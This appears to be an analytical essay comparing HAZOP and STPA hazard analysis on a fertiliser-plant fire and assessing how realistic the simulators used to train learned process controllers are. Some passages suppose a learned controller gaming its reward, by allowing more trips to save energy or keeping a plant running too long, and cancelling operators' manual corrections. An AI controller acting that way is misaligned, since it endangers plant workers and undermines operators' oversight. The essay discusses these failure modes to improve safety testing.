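Both teams studied the system that removes carbon dioxide, which has automatic and human controls. Plants that make ammonia for fertiliser usually get their hydrogen from natural gas, and carbon dioxide comes with it. Any that remained would harm the catalyst that makes the ammonia. The removal system takes out most of it, and a reactor called a methanator turns the rest into methane:

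CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

This reaction releases about 165 kJ per mole of carbon dioxide. Heating a mole of the gas mixture by one degree takes roughly 30 J, so each extra 1% of carbon dioxide makes the gas about 55 K hotter. If the removal system works badly, the methanator can overheat, so an automatic shutdown, or trip, protects it.

The hydrogen fire involved a seal-gas supply valve. Plants feed seal gas to the seals around a rotating shaft to stop the fluid inside the machine from leaking out. The valve needed to close whenever the methanator tripped, but the HAZOP did not identify that requirement, and the missing cutoff contributed to the fire. Leveson does not explain how the hydrogen escaped or what tripped the methanator.

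The HAZOP's leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team also used a version of layer of protection analysis to check whether each hazard had enough independent safeguards. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". Although the team had considered automatic shutdowns at length, it missed the link between one shutdown and one valve.

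The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. Its members knew the system less well, though they could ask questions that came up during the analysis. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that followed.

### How each method could have reached the hazard

Both methods found physical problems such as a blocked valve. Jamal and colleagues list eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP did not adequately consider. Several are in the automation, such as unsafe logic, a missing safety function, or a trip that works in all but one case. Others arise when people and controllers have wrong or missing information about each other. For example, an operator may misunderstand the automation, or may respond to a condition by opening a valve by hand just as that condition triggers a trip downstream.

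Leveson gives no count for any of the eleven and connects only the seal-gas valve to an actual fire. She also doesn't report whether the HAZOP found anything that the STPA missed, so the comparison can't show whether STPA could replace a HAZOP or should only supplement one.

The questions in this table are invented, but they show where the methods differ.

| Analysis | Starting point | Question |
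|---|---|---|
| HAZOP of the seal-gas line in normal operation | MORE flow | What if too much seal gas flows? |
| HAZOP of the control signals | NO signal from the trip to the valve | What if the valve never gets the signal? |
| HAZOP of a methanator trip | MORE flow | What if seal gas keeps flowing after the trip? |
| STPA | "Close the seal-gas valve", not given | When is it dangerous to leave the valve open? |

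The first question would probably not lead the team to the fire, because seal gas should flow in normal operation. The second works only if the design already includes a signal from the trip to the valve. If the designers never thought of that signal, the team has nothing to apply a guideword to.

Analysts can ask the STPA question even without that link, but they must have included the valve in their control structure and must consider a tripped methanator as one of the situations. The third question, from a HAZOP, would work equally well, provided the team analyses the trip separately from normal running.

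### The explosion at Moerdijk

Leveson argues more broadly that HAZOP and other traditional tools rest on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst and warming it with ethylbenzene. The catalyst and ethylbenzene reacted and produced gas. An automatic system had closed the gas discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, and this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

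The protection system and relief valves all worked as designed. As at the fertiliser plant, an automatic protective action mattered because it affected something else.

However, Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk came after the explosion. Before it, everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. An STPA team would probably have believed it too. The team might still have asked what happens when the discharge line closes while gas is building up, and that question alone could have justified the study.

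Leveson had made a similar case before with Stephanopoulos, a chemical engineer, in *A System-Theoretic, Control-Inspired View and Approach to Process Safety*, which starts from the observation that the process industry does not seem to be making much progress in reducing accidents. Her 2026 paper is more cautious than its title. It describes HAZOP as very powerful and says scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning and studies of relative cost are still needed. It adds that the industry has to improve its tools even if STPA turns out not to be the answer.

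### How much one fire can prove

Leveson's main complaints about other published comparisons are that the HAZOP teams are usually experts while the STPA teams are often beginners, and that the systems are often very simple. The fertiliser study avoids both problems. It also checks the analyses against a real event, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) names as one way to assess such methods. Researchers more often compare only the methods' outputs with each other.

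But the study's design favours whichever method is used second. When a HAZOP finds a flaw and the engineers fix it, that flaw never causes an incident. The remaining incidents are mostly ones the HAZOP missed, so it gets little credit for the flaws it found.

Suppose a plant has 20 serious flaws, and HAZOP and STPA each have a 90% chance of finding any given one. On average, the HAZOP finds 18. The other two stay in the plant, and one of them starts a fire. An STPA team that then studies the original design has a 90% chance of finding that flaw. STPA would therefore seem better than HAZOP in nine out of ten such studies, even though the two methods are equally good.

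The study can't show whether the HAZOP team missed the flaw through bad luck or because HAZOP teams share a blind spot for this kind of flaw, as Leveson argues. A second HAZOP team, also unaware of the fire, would have been a good control. It would probably miss the flaw too if there is a shared blind spot, whereas in the invented example it would find the flaw nine times out of ten.

Another weak point is that Leveson does not say who answered the STPA team's questions. The answers drew only on material from before the plant started up, but if whoever gave them knew about the fire, an unusually detailed answer about one valve could have been a hint.

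The researchers were probably not neutral either. The reference in Leveson's paper scrambles the authors' names, but they seem to include John Thomas, her co-author on the STPA handbook. Thomas had been developing the method at MIT since at least 2012 (*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). In teaching slides that compare STPA with HAZOP and two other methods on a simple cooling system, Thomas (2020) says he selected the STPA results to show the key differences. That is reasonable in a lecture, but such an example can't show which method finds more.

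Inventors of other methods have also compared them with HAZOP, and they tend to get similar results. The consultancy Primatech (2008) tried its own method, Major Hazard Analysis, on an ammonia plant and a urea-handling process, and reported finding more scenarios in less time than with HAZOP. STPA and Major Hazard Analysis may both be better than HAZOP, but people may also get more out of a method they helped to invent.

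The fertiliser result is still useful. A small team with limited knowledge of the plant found a real hazard that a large, experienced team had missed, and it was the kind of hazard STPA should be good at finding. That is a decent reason to run an STPA alongside a HAZOP on a heavily automated plant, but it is much weaker evidence that STPA finds more hazards in general.

*A Comprehensive Review of Hazards Identification and Risk Assessment in Ammonia Plants* (Cojocaru and Pattabathula, 2023) draws on a collection of over 300 past and potential causes of incidents, which researchers could use for a larger test. They could give the same plant design to several HAZOP teams and several STPA teams, and count how many of the relevant causes each team found. Experienced engineers would already know some of the incidents, but that would help both kinds of team.

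### What HAZOP practitioners reply

Process Improvement Institute, a firm that has led thousands of HAZOPs, calls the method "pretty good, if done right". The firm says a HAZOP will find nearly all major accident scenarios in advance if it has an expert team, up-to-date drawings and a separate analysis of the steps in start-up, shutdown and online maintenance.

A HAZOP team that analysed the methanator trip separately could have asked the third question in the table. Leveson reports that the actual team followed industry standards, but doesn't say whether it analysed trips separately.

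Anyone can use "if done right" to excuse any HAZOP failure, by treating a missed hazard as proof that the team did the study wrong. Leveson's complaint about inexperienced STPA teams can be used to excuse STPA's failures in the same way. A fair test has to define a competent analysis before anyone knows the result.

STPA is another way to cover trips. In the process safety conference paper *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards*, Grattan (2022) proposed it for transient operation, when the plant is between steady states.

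Practitioners also have a version of HAZOP for control systems, called control HAZOP or CHAZOP. *How CHAZOP & HAZOP Complement Each Other* (2024), a company blog post, presents it as a companion to ordinary HAZOP, which focuses on the process. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) notes that the HAZOP standard covers many industries and types of system, which leaves room for programmable ones.

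A control HAZOP could find many of the problems on Jamal's list. The guideword LATE, applied to a trip signal, covers slow logic, and AS WELL AS could prompt a team to consider two commands at once. Comparing STPA only with an ordinary HAZOP may therefore understate what HAZOP practitioners can do. A control HAZOP would still have difficulty identifying a safety function that nobody included in the design, because teams apply guidewords to what the design already contains.

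HAZOP specialists acknowledge other weaknesses. Primatech lists the limits of guidewords, the handling of deviations that spread, and the lack of guidance on finding causes, and argues that teams can partly compensate for these weaknesses once they know about them. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, go further and say that only a system approach can provide completeness. That claim is too strong, because STPA also depends on what its analysts think of, and no analysis can show that its own list is complete.

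Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to conduct than STPA and clearer to communicate, which matters when operators have to act on the results. Some practitioners combine the two. In *What's Wrong with HAZOPs?*, Duhon draws on more than 30 years of attending HAZOPs to offer a method that joins HAZOP, layer of protection analysis and STPA. He jokes that a project should expect eight good ideas from a HAZOP and 160 others, so a study that reports 436 actions may contain far fewer good ideas.

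### What a simulator would have to include

If a learned controller ran this carbon dioxide removal system, its simulator would need to model the gas composition, the temperatures and the flow of the liquid that absorbs the carbon dioxide. To reproduce the fire hazard, it would also need to model the methanator trip, the seal-gas valve, and the route the gas takes if the valve stays open. Without those parts, an agent could train indefinitely and never encounter the hazard, however large the penalty for a fire.

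On this plant the danger starts at the trip, so the simulation has to continue past it. Many training set-ups instead end the episode when the process crosses a limit.

The agent could still make a fire more likely without touching the valve. If rewarded for saving energy, it might circulate less of the absorbing liquid and let more carbon dioxide through. An extra 0.5% of carbon dioxide would make the gas in the methanator about 27 K hotter and bring it closer to a trip. If a trip lowers the reward only slightly, through lost production, the agent may allow more trips, and each one is another chance for the seal-gas valve to stay open.

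The direct remedy is an interlock that closes the valve when the methanator trips. It belongs in the plant's protection system, not in the agent's reward or in a shield that only checks the agent's actions. The hazard analysis could also give the agent's designer a limit on how often the agent may cause a trip.

The analysts would have to work from drawings of the real plant, because a control structure based on the simulator would leave the seal-gas valve out of the STPA as well.

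## How realistic the simulated plants and hazards were

A controller that never breaks a limit in simulation may still be dangerous on a real plant. The simulated dynamics may be wrong; for example, the real reactor may heat up faster. The simulator may also leave out the hazard, as most simulators of the fertiliser plant would leave out the overlooked valve cutoff. Or the limit may have little to do with danger. A simulator can do well on one of these points and badly on the others.

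### The Tennessee Eastman process

Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, published the Tennessee Eastman process as a test for control methods. It makes two liquid products, G and H, from gases:

A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

The two main reactions give off heat, and two others make by-products. A separation stage removes the products and returns unused reactants to the reactor. A controller can adjust 12 valves and use 41 measurements.

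According to *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (2022), the model represents an actual process, but Eastman changed some details to protect its secrets. Outsiders therefore can't easily check it against plant records. The simulated measurement noise is typical of each type of instrument, and composition readings arrive more slowly than temperatures, pressures and flows.

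Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, uses a revised version with 50 state variables and 28 disturbances that researchers can switch on. The simulated plant trips when

- the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa
- the reactor temperature reaches 175 °C
- the liquid volume leaves its permitted range, which is 2–24 m³ in the reactor, 1–12 m³ in the separator and 1–8 m³ in the stripper (a vessel that purifies the product).

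Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, used a general-purpose language model to supervise ordinary control loops rather than training a controller. Without the language model, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. With the main version of it, the plant never tripped. But a fixed table of rules also prevented every trip, because the dangerous scenarios only required switching on protective controls that the baseline had left off. The language model was much better than the rules at identifying the cause of the problem.

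Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023) report in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* that early reinforcement-learning agents struggled to match conventional controllers on this process. They therefore kept the conventional controller and trained an agent to add a correction to its actions. The agent's reward is the negative of the total distance between the measurements and their targets, with no extra penalty for approaching a trip.

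*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing policies after training. The method searches for the conditions in which a policy begins to fail, then approves the policy, rejects it or falls back on a conventional controller. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process with 21 disturbances, noisy sensors and sticking valves. Of the policies the method approved, 5.1% were unsafe by the paper's definition. The method needs a list of the conditions a policy must handle, and a HAZOP could supply the abnormal ones.

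### PC-Gym and similar suites

PC-Gym consists of small open-source simulations. Besides the textbook tank, it has an extraction column modelled with ten equations, a crystalliser modelled with five, and four connected water tanks. Users can add constraints, which Bloor and colleagues say may represent safety limits, equipment capabilities or product quality. The software handles all three in the same way.

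*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of planning problems with constraints, describes PC-Gym as enforcing operational safety. That is true only if the user picks a limit related to safety.

Other public simulators are closer to industrial practice. IndPenSim models penicillin production, and its developers checked it against records from ten 100,000-litre vessels. It can simulate faults in stirring, air supply and sensors. Simethy chose it for this realism and tested an agent against such faults in *Implementation and assessment of Advanced Reinforcement Learning methods*, a master's thesis written with the engineering company ABB.

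*OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated reactor and distillation column with equipment that the smaller suites lack, including standby pumps, a blowdown valve for releasing gas and a simplified relief valve. Individual pieces of equipment can fail during a run. The controller is again a language model.

### The cases compared

The tables cover the main simulated plants from this and earlier sections. "None reported" means that the study does not describe any.

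| Plant | Size | Source of the model | Check against plant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styrene reactor, Marques and Alvarez | 4 balances, 2 adjustable flows | Published benchmark | None reported |
| Vinyl acetate reactor, Durkin and colleagues | 3 measurements, 2 actions | Published constants | None reported |
| PC-Gym tank | 2 states, 1 action | Textbook | None reported |
| Tennessee Eastman | 50 states, 12 valves | Real plant, details altered | None reported |
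| Paper machine, Jang and colleagues | 18 sensors, 3 actuators | Proprietary simulator | Yes, production records |
| IndPenSim | 36 parameters for the fungus alone | Earlier research model | Yes, ten vessels |
| Ship ventilation, Shahinas | 66 observations, 6 settings | Building simulator and a surrogate | None reported |
| Platform doors | 24 states, 2 commands | Written from the STPA | None reported |
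| Delivery drone | Not reported | Small commercial quadcopter | None reported |

The second table lists what can go wrong in each simulation, and which protections it includes.

| Plant | Sensors | Valves and other actuators | Start-up and shutdown | Trips and relief | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styrene reactor | None reported | Flow limits | None reported | None reported | None reported |
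| Vinyl acetate reactor | Noise | Limits on coolant | Start-up | None reported | None reported |
| PC-Gym tank | Noise | Limits on coolant | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Tennessee Eastman | Noise | Sticking valves in some studies | Shutdown ends the run | Trips end the run | None reported |
| Paper machine | Noise, drift | Delay | None reported | None reported | None reported |
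| IndPenSim | Noise, faults | Stirrer and air-supply faults | Whole batch | None reported | None reported |
| Ship ventilation | None reported | Limits on settings | None reported | None reported | None; passengers follow a schedule |
| Platform doors | Always correct | Always obey | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Delivery drone | Noise, delay, lost view | Noisy or late response | Take-off and landing, no results given | None reported | None reported |

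None of the studies in the table simulates operators, and almost none simulates trips, although a real reactor of any significant size would have trips. Few simulate start-up, partly because it is hard to model. Brandner and Lucia list it among the features that can make a process model too complex for predictive control.

### Whether the dynamics are right

In their survey, Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a model from doubt about the model itself. An engineer may trust the equations of a reactor without knowing tomorrow's feed temperature. Training the controller on many feed temperatures helps with that uncertainty, but it does not help if the equations leave out a reaction.

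Results can deteriorate quickly even when only the operating conditions change. Across two simulated plants, Jang and colleagues found that 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe when conditions matched the assumed ones, 7.2% when conditions shifted by 10%, and 19.4% when they shifted by 30%. Recalibrating the method reduced the last figure to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator.

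The simulated paper machine was checked more carefully than most. The spread of its measurements, their pattern over time and their response to sudden changes were compared with held-out production records. But production records mostly describe normal operation, and operators don't let a large reactor run away to collect data. A simulator can therefore match years of records near the normal temperature and still be badly wrong 40 K higher, in the range that matters most to a hazard team.

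The average error can also hide an important flaw in a model. The Aalto surrogate for the ship had a small average error but retained almost no information about earlier cabin temperatures.

The shield in Alhazmi's system checked some proposed actions on a copy of the plant model. The copy had the right equations but did not include the disturbance that was upsetting the plant, so the shield could predict that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip.

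### Whether the hazard can occur in the model

The Tennessee Eastman reactor is unstable without control and can at least begin to run away. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) reports an experiment that disturbed the gas purge instead of the temperature because temperature changes risked a runaway.

The simulation stops at the trip, so the reactor never bursts and no relief valve opens. The trip also can't fail, whereas a real one relies on sensors and valves that can. In Alhazmi's version, the trip responds to the true pressure and temperature rather than the measurements. An agent trained on this simulator could learn to rely on the trip always working.

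In PC-Gym, whether the agent can cause a runaway depends on the settings. The basic example lets the agent set the coolant between 295 and 302 K. With the textbook parameters and feed at 350 K, the tank would settle at about 329 K if the agent held the coolant at 302 K. The cool steady state disappears only when the coolant stays above about 303 K, so in this example even holding the coolant at its warmest would not start a runaway from normal conditions.

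With a feed temperature of 370 K, a constant coolant temperature would have to be below about 294 K to preserve the cool steady state, which is colder than the basic example allows. In a separate experiment, Bloor and colleagues trained two agents on feed temperatures from 330 to 370 K and then tested them at 375 K. The agent that had performed better within the training range did worse at 375 K because it reacted too aggressively and the reactor temperature spiked.

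*OperAItor*, by contrast, simulates a plant with a relief valve and pumps that can fail, but its reaction absorbs heat. Losing the heat supply would slow the reaction, so a study on this plant cannot test whether a controller prevents thermal runaway. It could test how a controller responds to rising pressure, since the reaction produces hydrogen.

A hazard team could check for such gaps before training by going through each row of the HAZOP worksheet and asking which simulator variables represent the deviation and its consequence. On the textbook tank, "LESS cooling" can pass because an engineer can reduce the heat-transfer term, but "NO mixing" fails. Any row that fails needs a better simulator or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent.

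### What a counted violation would be on a real plant

Studies often report a single number of violations, although "violation" can refer to very different events. In PC-Gym's demonstration, the upper temperature limit of 327 K is 23 K below the textbook's normal operating temperature for the same tank. Exceeding the limit may spoil the product's concentration, but it does not come close to causing an accident.

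The paper machine, which has some of the best validation in the tables, also has limits that concern quality. Jang and colleagues call them safety constraints, but the constraints require the paper's weight to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%, and breaking them produces bad paper.

The definition of an unsafe policy is also broad. Each run's score combines the rate of violations, the worst outcomes and the time taken to recover. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a policy is unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail. By the corresponding measure, 22.3% of ordinary PID controllers failed. Factories worldwide rely on such controllers, so a failure here can hardly mean an accident.

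Alhazmi counts both a trip and an orderly shutdown as failures. Shutting down does lose production and require a restart, when accidents are more common. But if a reactor has lost its cooling, the hazard analysis may require a prompt shutdown. Training an agent on this measure would not teach it to choose an orderly shutdown over a trip, and might teach it to avoid both by keeping the plant running too long.

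A reward can hide the difference too. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), an agent learns to bring a simulated plant back to normal after the pressure of its ethylene feed jumps to 120%. Each minute it receives

max(0, 1 − 50|s − σ|)

where s is a sensor reading and σ its normal value. The reward is 1 at the normal value and falls to zero at a deviation of 0.02. Any larger deviation also earns zero. The agent recovered better than a standard PID controller by this measure, but the measure gives it no reason to prefer a moderate deviation to a disastrous one.

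Counting quality faults and trips separately would be more useful than combining them into one total. Suppose one controller causes 40 quality faults and no trips in 100 runs, while another causes 5 quality faults and 3 trips. The second has far fewer violations, but a hazard team would probably prefer the first.

### What a model without operators leaves out

In real plants, control-room operators largely handle abnormal situations. They sometimes rescue the plant and sometimes make matters worse, and neither effect appears in a simulator without them. Alhazmi acknowledges that his study does not include a comparison with human operators.

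Such a simulator also omits disagreement between people and machines. In the doctoral thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, Wen (2023) examines what happens when an operator and an automatic controller observe different things, or interpret the same thing differently. Faulty sensors and cyberattacks can cause this. Wen demonstrates the problem on a simulated oil and gas separator and a stirred-tank reactor, where the automatic controllers use conventional PID and predictive control.

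In an invented example on the textbook tank, the controller's thermometer reads 5 K low, so with a setpoint of 350 K the controller holds the tank at 355 K. An operator notices the error on a second thermometer and lowers the coolant temperature by hand. As the tank cools to 350 K, the controller's reading falls to 345 K, and the controller raises the coolant temperature again, undoing the operator's correction.

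A learned controller may be especially prone to overriding operators if it was trained in a simulator without them. In such a simulator, any unexpected change in the coolant is a disturbance, and the agent earns more reward by cancelling it. On a real plant, the same agent would cancel an operator's correction. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) describes the general problem as one of priority, in which automation treats a human correction as an error, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example.

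The paper also lists typical failure probabilities for the layers that protect a plant. The values, which do not apply to trained policies, are 0.01 for a conventional control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.001. If one faulty thermometer gives the controller a wrong reading and also keeps the alarm from sounding, that probability can be as high as 0.01.

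Adding a crude simulated operator would not be hard. A few lines of code could override the controller's valve setting at random moments for several minutes and then return the valve to the controller, sometimes after making the wrong move. An STPA that includes the operators would help to choose these moves.

### A learned controller on a real distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a column that purifies butadiene. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how the controller took over this job. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored the article.

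The project went through four stages.

1. Engineers built a dynamic simulator from the plant's own data and trained the agent on it.
2. They examined its actions using plant data and their own knowledge. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the agent only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted.
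4. The agent then took control of the valves, within limits set by fixed rules. The existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off.

In early 2022 the agent ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Over the following year the agent used about 40% less steam than manual control, and it has been in routine use for more than four years.

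The simulated studies have nothing like the third stage, in which the agent made recommendations for six months while a person still made every decision. During that time the engineers could compare the agent with the real column. Some errors in the simulator would have shown up as recommendations that made no sense to the operators. The operators also gained experience with the agent before it took over, which should reduce the kind of conflict that Wen describes.

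The ENEOS case provides less evidence about hazards. The article mentions neither a HAZOP nor an STPA, and does not report how often the fixed limits or the automatic shutdowns had to intervene. ENEOS also chose a task with two valves, clear goals and operators who already knew it well. Four years without a serious event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.75 a year. That is far too short a period to measure the rate of an accident that engineers expect once in thousands of years, so the other safeguards still have to provide the protection. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, likewise says the agent "was never the only safety barrier".

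### In defence of simple plants

Simple simulators make tests cheap and repeatable. Alhazmi's 39 runs represent 78 days of plant time, and a full set cost about $3 to $90 in language-model fees. Nobody could deliberately upset a real plant so often. Alhazmi also gave every controller the same disturbances and measurement noise, which no real plant could repeat.

Other researchers can download PC-Gym and the Tennessee Eastman process to rerun the tests, but the paper machine is proprietary. Jang and colleagues offer a synthetic substitute that reproduces most of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This trade-off between realism and reproducibility is common because the companies with the best plant data have good reasons to keep it private.

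A small model also lets researchers work out the right answer. For the textbook tank, an engineer can calculate exactly which states lead to a runaway and check whether a shield blocks them. PC-Gym compares each agent with a predictive controller that has a perfect model and is given the disturbances in advance. On the textbook tank, three common algorithms came within 0.016 of that controller's normalised score, so testing on that tank alone would have made all three look nearly perfect. On the system of four water tanks, the gaps ranged from 0.58 to 0.95, even though that system has only four states.

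The strongest argument for simple plants is that they can rule methods out. If a shield fails to prevent a runaway reaction in the textbook tank, even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, it is unlikely to protect a real reactor, where it would have neither. Success on the tank is much weaker evidence than failure, because something the tank leaves out could still make the shield fail on a real reactor.

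The styrene reactor changes far more slowly than the textbook tank, so a controller that acts every few minutes might be adequate for the reactor but fail on the tank. Before rejecting a method that failed on the tank, researchers should check that the flaw responsible would also matter on a slower plant.

Much of the missing realism would be easy to add. Besides a faulty thermometer and a dirty heat-transfer surface, the textbook tank could have a trip with its own sensor that sometimes fails. For realistic valve faults, Simethy describes DAMADICS, a public simulator that covers 19 faults in the valves of a sugar factory and comes with real factory data. With these additions, the tank would still be small enough to analyse exactly, and the scenarios in several more rows of a HAZOP worksheet could occur in it.
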